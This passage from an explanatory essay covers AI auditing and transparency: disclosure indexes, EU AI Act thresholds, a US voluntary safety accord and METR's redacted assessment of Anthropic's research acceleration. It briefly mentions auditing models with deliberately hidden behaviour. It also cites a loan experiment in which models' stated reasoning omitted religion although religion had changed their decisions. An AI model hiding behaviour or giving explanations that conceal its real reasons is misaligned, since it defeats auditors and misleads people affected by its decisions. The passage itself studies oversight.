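Half of these models would have been much easier to audit with the training files, because 40,000 of the documents describe the hidden behaviour outright. Such outside-the-box access also lets auditors trace a fault to a particular dataset or decision, and aim their tests at likely weaknesses. The work of examining the training data depends on the amount of text, not the number of parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens are far too many for anyone to read, but a computer can search them if the auditor has some idea what to look for.

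Most developers publish little of this material. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The fall is probably smaller than it looks. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter criteria for several indicators. Its team also gathered the information for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, whereas in 2024 every company wrote its own report. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

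Training compute and training data were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Anyone who knew a model's training compute and its number of training tokens could work out its number of active parameters, so a company that wants to keep its model's size secret has a reason to withhold at least one of the first two figures.

Developers that publish their models' weights may still disclose little else. Wan and colleagues put DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba among the most influential developers of open models, but the three averaged only 30 on the index. Anyone can count their models' parameters exactly and record every activation, yet know little about the models' training text. The index is also dated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models it covered, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which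 were all several generations old by December 2026.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them if they don't. The version of the Act adopted in 2024 requires the documentation to include the number of parameters, but developers have to give it only to regulators who request it, not to the public, so researchers may still have to estimate a model's size.

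The Act uses training compute to decide which models carry heavier duties. In the 2024 text, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes these as obligations for "the largest models", but models can rank differently by size and by compute. Gopher's training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold, although it uses nearly six times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro's main training run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the threshold, so any substantial further training would have put it over.

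Compute is arguably a better basis for a regulator's threshold than parameter count. It usually tracks capability more closely, and capability determines how many behaviours an audit has to test. Compute is a poor guide to how hard a model's mechanism is to describe, but the threshold isn't meant to measure that.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them and that rest on a high-risk system, such as one for assessing creditworthiness. The organisation using the system has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Legislators have postponed the requirements for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

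A refused loan applicant would thus be entitled to reasons, though not to an account of the network's internals. But the reasons given may be false. Casper and colleagues cite a report from the US standards agency NIST, under which an accurate explanation must reflect the actual reason for an output or the system's actual process. They think black-box methods of explanation are often unreliable by that standard. In the loan experiment, the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned religion, even where changing the religion had changed the decision. A lender who passed that reasoning on might formally comply with the rule without telling the applicant the real reason for the refusal.

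The 2026 amendments also gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers over some systems built on general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, the office can carry out inspections, require companies to produce information, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues.

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page accord of 29 September 2026 in which six companies agreed to four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to test the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no legal requirements, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats it as a form of corporate self-policing.

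CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor's task is to judge whether a company's controls work, which calls for tests, logs and interviews more than for a description of the network. The size of the models therefore shouldn't be much of an obstacle, but limits on what the auditor can see and publish could be.

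### An audit with its best evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, had more access than outsiders usually get to a leading developer. The assessment audits a company's research rather than a single model, and nearly all of its evidence is outside-the-box. METR's list of what it could examine, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

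After about 11 weeks, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

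Published results show that scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR's assessment of what might slow further progress rested largely on material that Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the same data would support a different conclusion. METR was also not confident in that assessment, having changed its mind several times as new information arrived.

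Access to unpublished material made a difference to METR, which reviewed both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that the public version understated the acceleration in AI development.

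METR could have done this work on a model with any number of parameters. Secrecy, not model size, prevented others from checking it. METR had secured one useful protection, the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that they are taking the main conclusions partly on trust, which they would not know from an edited report that looked complete.

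A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason to withhold the material from the public, but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.
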